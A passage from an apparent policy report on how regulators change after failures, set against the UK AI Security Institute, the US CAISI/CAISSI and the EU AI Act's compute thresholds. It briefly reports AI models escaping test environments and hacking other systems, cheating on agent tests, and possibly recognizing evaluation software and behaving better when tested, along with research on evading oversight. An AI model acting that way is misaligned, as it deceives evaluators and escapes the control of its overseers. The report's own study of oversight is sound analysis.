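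Blame also depends on who assigns it. The Labour government that had created the FSA kept it after Northern Rock and supported closer supervision of banks. The Conservatives, who had promised in opposition to abolish it, announced soon after taking office that they would break it up. These different responses to the same failure fit Lewis's American evidence on party turnover. But one case can't establish a British pattern, and Greasley and Hanretty, who followed 723 arm's-length bodies in the UK from 1985 to 2008, found that a change of governing party had no effect on the risk of termination.

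### Did conflicting missions cause the failures?

Salazar said that MMS had to be divided because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) pairs this diagnosis with the question of whether separating the missions earlier would have made the spill less likely. The missions conflicted because oil that stays underground earns the government nothing, so an agency that collects revenue or sells leases has a motive not to slow drilling. The AEC had a similar motive to reassure people about reactors.

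*Structured to Fail* (Carrigan 2017) disputes this explanation for the Gulf spill, along with similar explanations that commentators gave for the financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. The revenue staff of MMS were based in Colorado and had trouble even exchanging data with the offshore staff, so it is difficult to see how they could have softened inspections in the Gulf. MMS was also not alone in favoring production. Between 1982 and 1995, congressional committees held 22 hearings that dealt substantially with offshore regulation, but they held only one between 1996 and 2009. *Why Agencies Fail*, a blog post on a Middlebury College site, goes further and argues that MMS did exactly what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it sped up BP's permits. If that's right, a separate safety bureau would have faced the same expectations from those members.

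There is something to be said for the conflict explanation all the same. An official board concluded in September 2010 that the emphasis on developing oil and gas might have come at the expense of the environment. Carrigan, in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, accepts that multiple missions can do harm and thinks they typically do most when they conflict with the targets of a program. A 2006 law told MMS to try to lease 8.3 million acres within a year. Under that kind of deadline, an employee who raises an environmental objection is also holding up a colleague's target. (The 2026 merger order denies that organizational deficiencies were a root cause of the disaster, but it also commits the merged agency to the administration's "energy dominance" policy, so its account of the old conflict deserves some suspicion.)

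A regulator can still have a conflict of interest in practice after lawmakers remove it from the statute. Congress deleted the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, after a crash in Florida. Twenty-two years later, the FAA was still relying on employees of Boeing, which wanted its plane in service quickly.

How a government responds to a regulatory failure may depend more on whether the agency had conflicting missions than on the failure itself. Politicians can split up an agency that has several missions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had only one when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. A presidential commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but President Carter kept the NRC and gave its chairman more power. An institute that only tests AI models also has a single mission, so a government can't split it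 that way and has to reform it, close it or merge it into another body.

### How well the changed regulators performed

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island thought that some of the AEC's old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC more than four years after the split. That isn't very surprising, since the NRC had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and its licensing law.

BSEE also kept old practices from MMS, which investigators had criticized for having no requirements on how to plan an investigation or document evidence. According to GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016), BSEE was still relying on policies and procedures from before the spill and had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine. It had also reversed one of its own reforms. In 2011 it had regional environmental staff report directly to headquarters so that environmental concerns would get proper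 weight. In February 2015 it put them back under regional directors, and GAO could find no reason for this in the planning documents.

GAO added the restructuring to its list of high-risk government programs in 2017. In a separate report, it doubted that BSEE's leaders were committed enough for the agency's management reforms to succeed. According to Energy Workforce's *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight Removed from GAO High Risk List*, BSEE then carried out more than 180 planned actions, and the restructuring came off the list in 2021. That was almost 11 years after Salazar signed the order. Energy Workforce is an industry group that works with the regulator, but GAO made the decision to remove the restructuring from the list.

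Drilling rules changed much faster than the regulator did. A regulation with stricter standards for wells and blowout preventers took effect on 14 October 2010, less than six months after the explosion and almost a year before BSEE existed. MMS had issued a safety directive in June, but a federal court voided it because the agency had skipped the public consultation that the law requires. The October rule addressed many of the same issues, and neither measure required a new agency.

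Splitting up MMS took more than 16 months from order to completion. If breaking up an AI regulator took as long, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about tenfold in the meantime at AISI's five-month doubling time, while much of the staff's attention went to the reorganization. Extra money can help, and MMS's successors did get some. The Obama administration asked for an additional $91 million for the 2011 budget, partly for safety and partly to pay for the split.

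The other records are mixed. An independent inquiry in 2020 found that the FCA had failed to supervise London Capital & Finance effectively before that investment firm collapsed. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and federal investigators later listed weak FAA oversight of Boeing among the contributing causes. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law that strengthened the FDA's powers had cut the number of new drugs by more than half with little benefit to patients, although other economists have attributed part of the decline to other causes.

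These six cases don't show how a replaced regulator would have performed if it had been reformed instead, or the reverse. A reformed MMS might or might not have updated its investigation manual by 2016. James and colleagues found that British replacement agencies performed no better than their predecessors, which is better evidence on this question than any of the six cases.

### Gradual change between scandals

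Some political scientists think that the search for dramatic moments of reform or replacement misses most of what happens. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen, in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), and James Mahoney and Thelen, in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), argue that institutions can change profoundly by small steps. Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four ways:

- Layering adds new rules on top of old ones or beside them.
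- Drift leaves the rules alone while circumstances change, so that the rules have different effects.
- Conversion turns existing rules to new purposes.
- Displacement removes the old rules and puts new ones in their place.

In their account, which of these occurs depends on whether defenders of the existing rules can veto a change and how much discretion officials have in applying the rules. When vetoes are strong, they expect wide discretion to produce drift and little discretion to produce layering. When vetoes are weak, wide discretion should produce conversion and little discretion should produce displacement.

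MMS is a good case for testing this because its records cover nearly three decades. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many new deepwater leases, and companies moved into water where the technology for drilling safely didn't yet exist. Safety regulation did not keep pace. The theory predicts this drift because the oil industry had powerful friends in Congress and MMS had considerable freedom in how strictly to regulate. There was also some conversion, since MMS began in the 1990s to use its existing powers more cooperatively, settling issues with industry through joint committees.

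Mahoney and Thelen's theory fits events after April 2010 less well. Defenders of the old arrangements were briefly too weak to block anything, so the theory predicts displacement or conversion. Salazar's order looked like displacement, but the old working practices survived it. The changes that mattered for drilling were new safety requirements added to the existing law. This is layering, which the theory predicts when vetoes are strong. The theory could still hold if the industry regained its influence within months, and the polls and press coverage give some support for that.

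A further difficulty is that several of the requirements were much older than the spill. MMS and the oil industry had been working since the early 1990s on the idea that companies should keep formal plans for managing safety hazards. MMS began to draft a rule in 2006, and its interim successor made the plans compulsory in October 2010. The FDA's history is similar. Senator Estes Kefauver had been pushing a drug bill for some time before the thalidomide scandal rescued it. Both measures were developed gradually, but it took a scandal to get them adopted.

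Drift resembles what ecologists call obsolescence, except that drift often benefits somebody. An obsolete organization has usually failed to notice a change or been unable to keep up with it. But if AI companies benefit from a rule that no longer covers their newest models, they have reason to oppose any update, and a regulator that blames its own slowness would be addressing the wrong problem.

### Famous failures are a biased sample

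People remember the MMS case partly because the government broke up the agency. A regulator that fails and then carries on as before leaves much less of a record, so a list of famous cases makes government responses look more common than they are.

The distortion could be large. Suppose 200 regulators fail, and governments replace 20, reform 60 and leave 120 alone. If historians write about 80 percent of the replacements, 40 percent of the reforms and 5 percent of the cases of inaction, the literature contains 16 replacements, 24 reforms and 6 cases of inaction. Replacement then appears to follow 35 percent of failures, when the true figure is 10 percent. The six histories here have another defect. The Office of Technology Assessment and the FDA hadn't clearly failed, and energy policy contributed a lot to the AEC's end. Greasley and Hanretty studied a larger sample and found that British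 bodies meant to make regulation credible were less likely than others to end in any given year, which suggests that replacing a regulator is comparatively unusual.

A fairer test would start with failures and follow every regulator involved, including those that were neither reformed nor replaced. Finance is the most promising field, since almost every country supervises its banks and many have had banking crises. In a 2013 article, *The Politics of Financial Regulatory Agency Replacement*, Johannes Kleibl examined when governments replace financial regulators. In his 2014 thesis, *The political economy of financial regulatory agencies*, he remarked that the financial crisis had exposed how little political scientists could say about such agencies.

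Christopher Gandrud's *The diffusion of financial supervisory governance ideas* (2014) examines why governments adopted the designs that international experts were promoting, using data on 83 countries and jurisdictions from the 1980s to 2007. It uses the same kind of hazard model as Lewis's study of US agencies, along with a version that allows for several possible outcomes. Banking crises made adoption more likely in some circumstances, and so did the example of certain groups of peer countries. A government in a crisis has little time to invent a regulator, so it tends to take a design that is already available and respectable. If AI policy works the same way, the designs in circulation before a disaster will strongly influence what governments build after it.

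The design that governments consider respectable can change, however. Central banks' reputations suffered in the banking crises before the 2000s, and many governments moved supervision to separate unified authorities such as the FSA. After the global financial crisis the trend reversed, and fourteen countries gave their central banks a larger role in supervision, according to a World Economic Forum article (2015). Both shifts took power away from the institutions that had held it when the crises occurred. The US Federal Reserve is an exception. In 2010, legislators discussed taking away some of its regulatory powers but gave it more, perhaps because no other American body could plausibly have supervised the largest banks.

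## What has happened to the government institutes that test AI models?

The British and American institutes that test AI models have had seven names between them since April 2023, and neither has closed. Politicians renamed them around a summit, after a change of government, or when they preferred different wording. No disaster prompted the changes, unlike the breakup of the offshore drilling regulator after the Gulf oil spill. The name changes are little evidence of how well either institute keeps up with the models it tests.

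### Britain's taskforce becomes an institute

In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are the large general-purpose systems that companies build products on, and the taskforce was meant to help Britain develop them, use them and make them safe. Safety research became its main focus after Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair that summer. In September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The safety researchers moved to the institute, while work on finding public-sector uses for AI stayed in the science ministry.

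The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute to learn about AI, and nobody promised that it would restrain companies. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says that only governments can run tests that touch on national security, because the tests require very sensitive information, and that governments can't regulate AI well until they understand it better. The institute's aim was to keep Britain and the world from being surprised by progress in AI.

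By June 2026 the renamed AI Security Institute (AISI) had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also had priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources and more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. Its managers say they designed it "like a startup in the government".

A government startup would usually fail at hiring, since the civil service normally fills posts through open competition and pays much less than AI companies do. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with attracting top technical people despite the lower pay. They point to the Civil Service Commission, which enforces the competition rule and has allowed urgent, specialist recruitment to meet a government priority. Fast hiring helps an institute change its mix of skills, which weakens one of the internal obstacles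 on Hannan and Freeman's list. However, staff who can move quickly from a company into government can presumably return just as quickly.

AISI's leadership hasn't been especially stable. It had an interim director in June 2026 and a new director, Henry de Zoete, by September. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

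The institute also survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in July 2024, even though James and colleagues found that British ministers tend to end agencies that their predecessors created. In November 2026 the Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, publicly credited his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak with founding it.

For the most part, the change from "safety" to "security" in the institute's name in February 2025 did not reduce its work to catching hackers and terrorists. The government announced at the time that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that it would have a new team on criminal misuse. But Kyle also warned Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves and not only from people who misuse them. AISI later studied such risks. Its research areas in June 2026 included whether AI systems behave as intended, how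 to control one that doesn't, and whether a system could copy itself or evade oversight.

### The American institute changes its purpose

The US government founded its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, as the campaign group ControlAI notes in a brief for lawmakers. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In June 2025, five months after Donald Trump returned to office, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

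Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, calls that renaming more than cosmetic, and the center's official tasks support this. They include assessing "adversary" AI systems and guarding against burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center:

- spreading AI through the US economy
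- shaping international conditions in favor of American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting secure deployment
- protecting American AI from adversaries

The word "safety" doesn't appear among them.

This was not simply a partisan reversal, however. While the body was still the AI Safety Institute, two members of Congress, the Republican John Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, urged it to test the most advanced Chinese models and compare them with American ones, according to ANI's *US lawmakers urge AI Safety Institute to counter China's growing AI threat*. The center also still evaluates dangers that worried its founders, such as help with biological and chemical weapons.

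The center got its third name for reasons unrelated to its work. At the end of September 2026, Trump officially replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those that the Commerce Department gave CAISI in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

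CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). In April 2026 officials hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. OpenAI, whose models CAISI is supposed to test, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

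The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* also judges the government's capacity insufficient for extreme risks, and proposes a much larger "CAISI+" with its own high-security computers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a more specific version of this point in its comments on a proposed law-like framework for frontier AI, under which the center would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. The center couldn't block a release, however, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that the center had the staff and tools to finish on time.

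A hypothetical example shows how quickly that could go wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released six models a year, there would be about 30 to test. A team that needs four weeks per model can test 13 a year, so two teams could test 26 and would miss four. If models became able to work on longer tasks and a proper test took eight weeks, the same two teams could test only 13 models and would miss 17, even if they lost no staff and made no mistakes. They would also miss a 30-day deadline on every test.

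### Which changes were reforms?

None of the five renamings gave either institute the power to compel a company to do anything. Outcomes for staff, agreements and research varied more.

| Change | Staff | Agreements with companies | Work | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, September 2023: Frontier AI Taskforce | Stayed | Continued | Already moving toward safety | New name |
| UK, November 2023: AI Safety Institute | Safety researchers stayed | Continued | Safety testing kept, public-sector uses left behind | Reform |
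| UK, February 2025: AI Security Institute | Stayed | Continued | Bias excluded, most other research kept | New name, slightly narrower remit |
| US, June 2025: CAISI | Some left | Renegotiated | Turned toward security and competition with China | Reform |
| US, autumn 2026: CAISSI | Some senior officials due to move to the White House | No announced change | Same list of tasks | New name, but see below |

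The June 2025 change is the hardest to classify. The center's stated goals changed, and officials renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Someone who cared mainly about the original goals could reasonably call that a replacement. But the center stayed inside NIST and kept testing models, and by June 2026 it had added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It survived by Lewis's rule because its location stayed the same. "Reform" seems the better word, provided it isn't taken to imply improvement.

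When the center was renamed in autumn 2026, White House officials were also taking over its direction, a more important change that had no official announcement. Hannan and Freeman count authority among an organization's core features, but not its name. A dataset compiled from official names would record the renaming and miss the change in authority.

The international network of these institutes has also dropped the word "safety" from its name. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and NIST now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. It still publishes shared advice on testing, including a list of key practices and open questions, so only the name seems to have changed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count institutes similar to AISI in ten other countries, often set up with British help. Australia's is called the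 AI Safety Institute, and AISI agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with it.

### How quickly the institutes learn

An institute with a stable budget can have outdated tests, and one that often changes directors can have very good tests, so judging how fast an institute learns requires separate evidence.

The evidence is fairly strong for AISI. Besides the harder cyberattack simulations it built in 2026, it has an unusual asset in Inspect, its open-source software for running evaluations. A tester specifies a set of tasks, how the model can attempt them (with tools such as a web browser) and how to score the results. Because these parts are separate, staff can run an old test on a new model as soon as they have access to it, or write a new test without rebuilding the rest. In terms of Hannan and colleagues' model, a change to one test forces few changes elsewhere.

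Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. An improvement made in London can therefore reach testers in other countries without any agreement between governments, and because the code is public, it would remain available if AISI closed. However, institutes that use the same software may share blind spots. If a model learned to recognize the typical form of Inspect tests and behave better in them, it could mislead several governments at once.

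The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also publicly corrected its own measurements, for example by shortening its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks. In May 2026 it published a study of whether AI systems will become harder to oversee and how well today's oversight methods would work on more capable models. This kind of learning is more useful than adding tests because it concerns the institute's core technology.

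The American center has also kept learning. NIST has recently published work on the statistics of AI evaluations and on monitoring models after release, and the center's staff have written about models that cheat on tests of AI agents. The center evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and it has arranged to help federal agencies evaluate AI systems before buying them. After models escaped from test environments in the summer, it issued advice on preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation.

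On 24 November it published a draft on measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. On AISI's trend, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow by about half during that 90-day period. A guide to method probably won't become outdated that fast, though a list of specific tests might.

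The center's tests of American models are harder to judge, because outsiders can't see the results. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August, members of Congress began to ask why. The Associated Press wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, but that was an overstatement, since guidance had appeared that autumn. The center also completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. Both of the model assessments among NIST's recent updates, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, concern Chinese models.

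Some of this secrecy may be justified, since a detailed report on how well a model finds software flaws could help people who want to exploit them. But the secrecy also removes the easiest way for anyone outside the government to check whether the center is keeping up.

### Testing by invitation

Both institutes need companies' consent to test models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and only legislation could give it that power. CAISI's mandate also rests on voluntary agreements, but the US government can pressure companies in other ways. Earlier in 2026, it used export controls to keep Anthropic's newest models from foreigners.

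Voluntary access lets AISI's staff advise on safety decisions and see how companies develop their models. A law could require a company to hand over a model, but it would be much harder to write one that required its engineers to be frank. The arrangement also makes the institute careful, because its directors would annoy the companies that give it access if they campaigned for compulsory testing. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

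In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and was offering it only to a set of US organizations. It was the second time within a month that the company had not submitted a model for testing, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

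The administration then reversed itself. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with AISI before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic was already withholding Mythos 5.1 before the first report, so AISI probably waited longer for some models.

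Task length grows only about 9 percent in 17 days on AISI's trend, so the institute's understanding of AI progress can't have suffered much. The harm is to the timing of individual tests. Suppose a company plans to release a model six weeks after finishing it, and an American review takes the first four. AISI would have two weeks left to test it before release. After that, it could still inform ministers, but it could no longer influence the company's decision to release the model.

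In August 2026, AISI would have rated highly on staff, money and methods, but those measures don't cover access, its weakest point. Nothing in the organizational research on inertia would have fixed that problem, since AISI didn't lose access by being slow.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help build a British industry of private AI evaluators, for example by setting requirements that an accreditation body could certify, and that it lead research on verifying how AI systems were built and tracing what agents do. They admit that helping to build an industry goes beyond AISI's remit and would need a political decision. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff. They are right to worry, because both suggestions need the kind of people AISI already finds expensive to hire.

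### Closer to the White House

On 12 October 2026, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarized the report, the officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

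Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope is that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts will carry out policy. Others think the center has little influence as a tiny part of a standards agency, and that working close to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps money.

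The move has some merit. If keeping up means getting someone with authority to act before serious harm occurs, giving testers direct access to the national cyber director removes several steps. The center also had little independence to lose. The Commerce Department founded it without a statute of its own, and officials could fire its director within days, so it lacked the fixed terms and legal basis that Lewis counted as insulation.

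So far, though, the evidence favors the critics. The budget was still $10 million in November, although it had been only a month or two, too soon to expect more. The record on openness is longer and worse. The White House finalized its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but didn't release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement in September with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came from Cairncross's office, which had also asked companies to withhold models from AISI. His office now has a say in what the center does, what the public learns about it and which foreign testers see the models first.

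Very few people would be able to tell if someone changed a finding, though none of this shows that anyone has.

### The British institute and the prime minister

AISI also has close ties to the prime minister. Leung advised him while she was the institute's technology chief, and AISI lists the backing of his office among its resources. In 2026 Burnham set up an AI Taskforce to lead the government's wider work on AI, and Leung became the taskforce's security adviser when she stepped back. Unlike the 2023 taskforce, which became the institute, the new one works alongside it, so the government has added a coordinating body instead of expanding AISI's remit.

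The day after access to American models returned, the government announced new measures against AI risks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government. Ministers would consider using a cybersecurity bill then in preparation to have serious AI incidents and near misses identified and reported. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how to respond to an incident involving autonomous agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but most of the plan consisted of ideas to explore, and the listed measures did not include a duty to give AISI access to models.

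Seven weeks later, on 29 November, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham, who read two passages from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far it would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without people. They concluded, also with high uncertainty, that unless something changes, AI could improve faster than people's means of overseeing and controlling it.

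Burnham published the letter that afternoon and set out four principles for international talks. People should keep control of AI at every level. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And governments should get as much benefit from AI as they can while limiting the dangers. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies after the summit in Miami, and Burnham wants to use the position to win support for these principles.

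The public response came remarkably quickly, a day after the warning, though the letter was less of a surprise than it looked. Burnham told the committee that he had taken considerable advice beforehand and had been talking to AI companies. The episode shows what an advisory institute can do when the politician above it wants to listen, but a prime minister with other priorities could have ignored the same letter.

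The principles don't yet give AISI any power it lacked in September. Liam Byrne, a member of the committee, asked whether the companies would follow them, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI in its safety work. Burnham replied that he had been speaking directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people there had told him intervention was needed.

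## How quickly can AI laws and technical standards be revised?

The European Commission has powers that AISI lacks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from companies that develop general-purpose AI models, test the models, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office, a department set up in 2024, does most of the supervising. But the Commission proposed the AI Act, which grants these powers, in April 2021, more than five years before it could use them.

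### From proposal to enforcement

The EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended use. It would have banned a few uses and set detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose model had no obvious place in this scheme, because one customer may use it to screen applicants and another to write poems. EU member states began discussing such models in late 2021 and agreed on a position in December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament added its own rules for general-purpose models in June 2023.

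| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
| Member states agree on rules for general-purpose AI | December 2022 | 20 |
| Negotiators settle the main terms, including a compute threshold | December 2023 | 32 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| Duties begin for new general-purpose models | August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 |
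| Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2027 | 79 |
| Duties begin for high-risk systems inside other products | August 2028 | 87 |

The slow start had one advantage, which was that the bill was still open when ChatGPT appeared, so legislators could add the new rules to it. If the Act had passed in early 2022, the EU would probably have had to amend it almost at once. The timing was mostly luck, though, and legislators won't be able to do the same after the next surprise because the Act is already law.

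Enforcement may be much quicker than lawmaking. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations would begin about four months after the Commission gained the power to open them, which would be fast for any regulator. However, the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The companies could argue for a long time about whether that exception covers an agent that escapes from a test.

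### Ways to revise the rules without a new law

EU legislators expected parts of the Act to become outdated, and they gave the Commission several ways to update them. The best known applies to the Act's threshold for computing power. The Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. The developer of such a model must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *Article 51* requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art.

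The Commission would change the number through a delegated act, a piece of secondary legislation that it writes itself. Parliament and the member states have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. With the usual four weeks of public comment, the procedure would take four to seven months once officials had a draft. The number was still $10^{25}$ in the version of the Act that applied from 27 July 2026, so the Commission had not changed it in the Act's first two years.

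The Commission may not have needed to change the threshold, because exceptions in both directions reduce the harm from an imperfect number. It can designate an individual model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A company whose model passes the threshold has two weeks to notify the AI Office, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The company can then try to show that the model's capabilities don't pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

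The Commission has made more use of guidelines, which explain how it reads the law. It began consulting on guidelines for general-purpose models in April 2025 and published them about three months later, two weeks before the duties applied. They contain a second compute threshold. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. That number isn't in the Act, so the Commission can change it by issuing new guidelines.

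Guidelines for high-risk systems have gone badly by comparison. The Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing them. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that officials wanted more time to deal with comments, and that this was the second missed deadline. The guidelines were still a draft in late July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). The difference is probably due to the number of people affected. A handful of companies build the largest models, whereas the high-risk rules apply to employers, hospitals, police forces and machine makers, who all have views on what should count as high-risk.

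The AI Office also organized a code of practice, a voluntary document that details how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. It took a little over nine months, from the end of September 2024 to 10 July 2025, and was finished ten weeks after the deadline in the Act. Most leading developers signed it, but Meta refused. The code is easier to update than the Act because revisions don't require a vote in Parliament. But companies can decline to sign a new version they dislike, so the AI Office can't revise the code much faster than developers will accept.

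Parliament and the member states can amend the Act itself fairly quickly when they want to. The Commission proposed a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, and they entered into force about eight months later, on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). In that time, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would roughly triple on AISI's five-month trend. Legislators had a strong reason to hurry, since the high-risk duties they wanted to postpone would otherwise have begun six days after the amendments took effect.

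Legislators also used the amendment to ban AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Writing a new rule is harder than postponing a duty, and the Commission hadn't included this ban in its proposal. According to the recitals (explanatory notes) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban also requires makers of systems with other purposes to have safeguards that match "state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably work. This duty gets stricter as safeguards improve, without anyone amending it, but a company can't look up in advance exactly what it has to do.

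### Why a compute threshold goes out of date

Regulators like training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, long before anyone can test the finished model. But training compute is only part of what makes a model capable. Bengio and colleagues describe large recent gains from "inference-time scaling", letting a model do more computation each time someone uses it to work through intermediate steps before answering. The gains are greatest on complex problems in mathematics, programming and science.

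Two rules of thumb show why the threshold misses this. For a typical language model with $N$ parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the computation needed to train it on $D$ tokens, or word fragments, and then to generate $T$ tokens is roughly

$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND \qquad C_{\text{use}} \approx 2NT$$

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. This takes about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just under the threshold. A 500-token answer takes about $10^{14}$ operations. If the model generates 50,000 tokens instead, most of them intermediate steps, it uses a hundred times as much computation and may solve much harder problems. The training total hasn't changed, so the model stays below the threshold.

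How much this matters depends on how well computation during use can substitute for training. Suppose, for illustration, that ten times the computation per answer improves a model as much as three times the training. With a hundred times the computation per answer, the model in the example would perform like one trained with nine times as many operations, or about $8 \times 10^{25}$, which is eight times the threshold. Users could increase the computation per answer months after the release, when the developer had already concluded that the extra duties didn't apply.

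The Act narrows this gap by counting all computation that improves a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by moving work to a later stage of training. The strongest models from the leading companies exceed the threshold anyway. The models most likely to escape it are smaller ones that are cheap enough for users to run for a long time. The Commission can designate such a model, but only after someone notices it.

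It isn't obvious whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. Training runs are growing, so a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models, which is a reason to raise it. But training methods are also becoming more efficient, and the threshold may need to fall because a model can become dangerous with less computation. I think this conflict is the better explanation of why the Commission hasn't changed the threshold, although it may also have been short of time.

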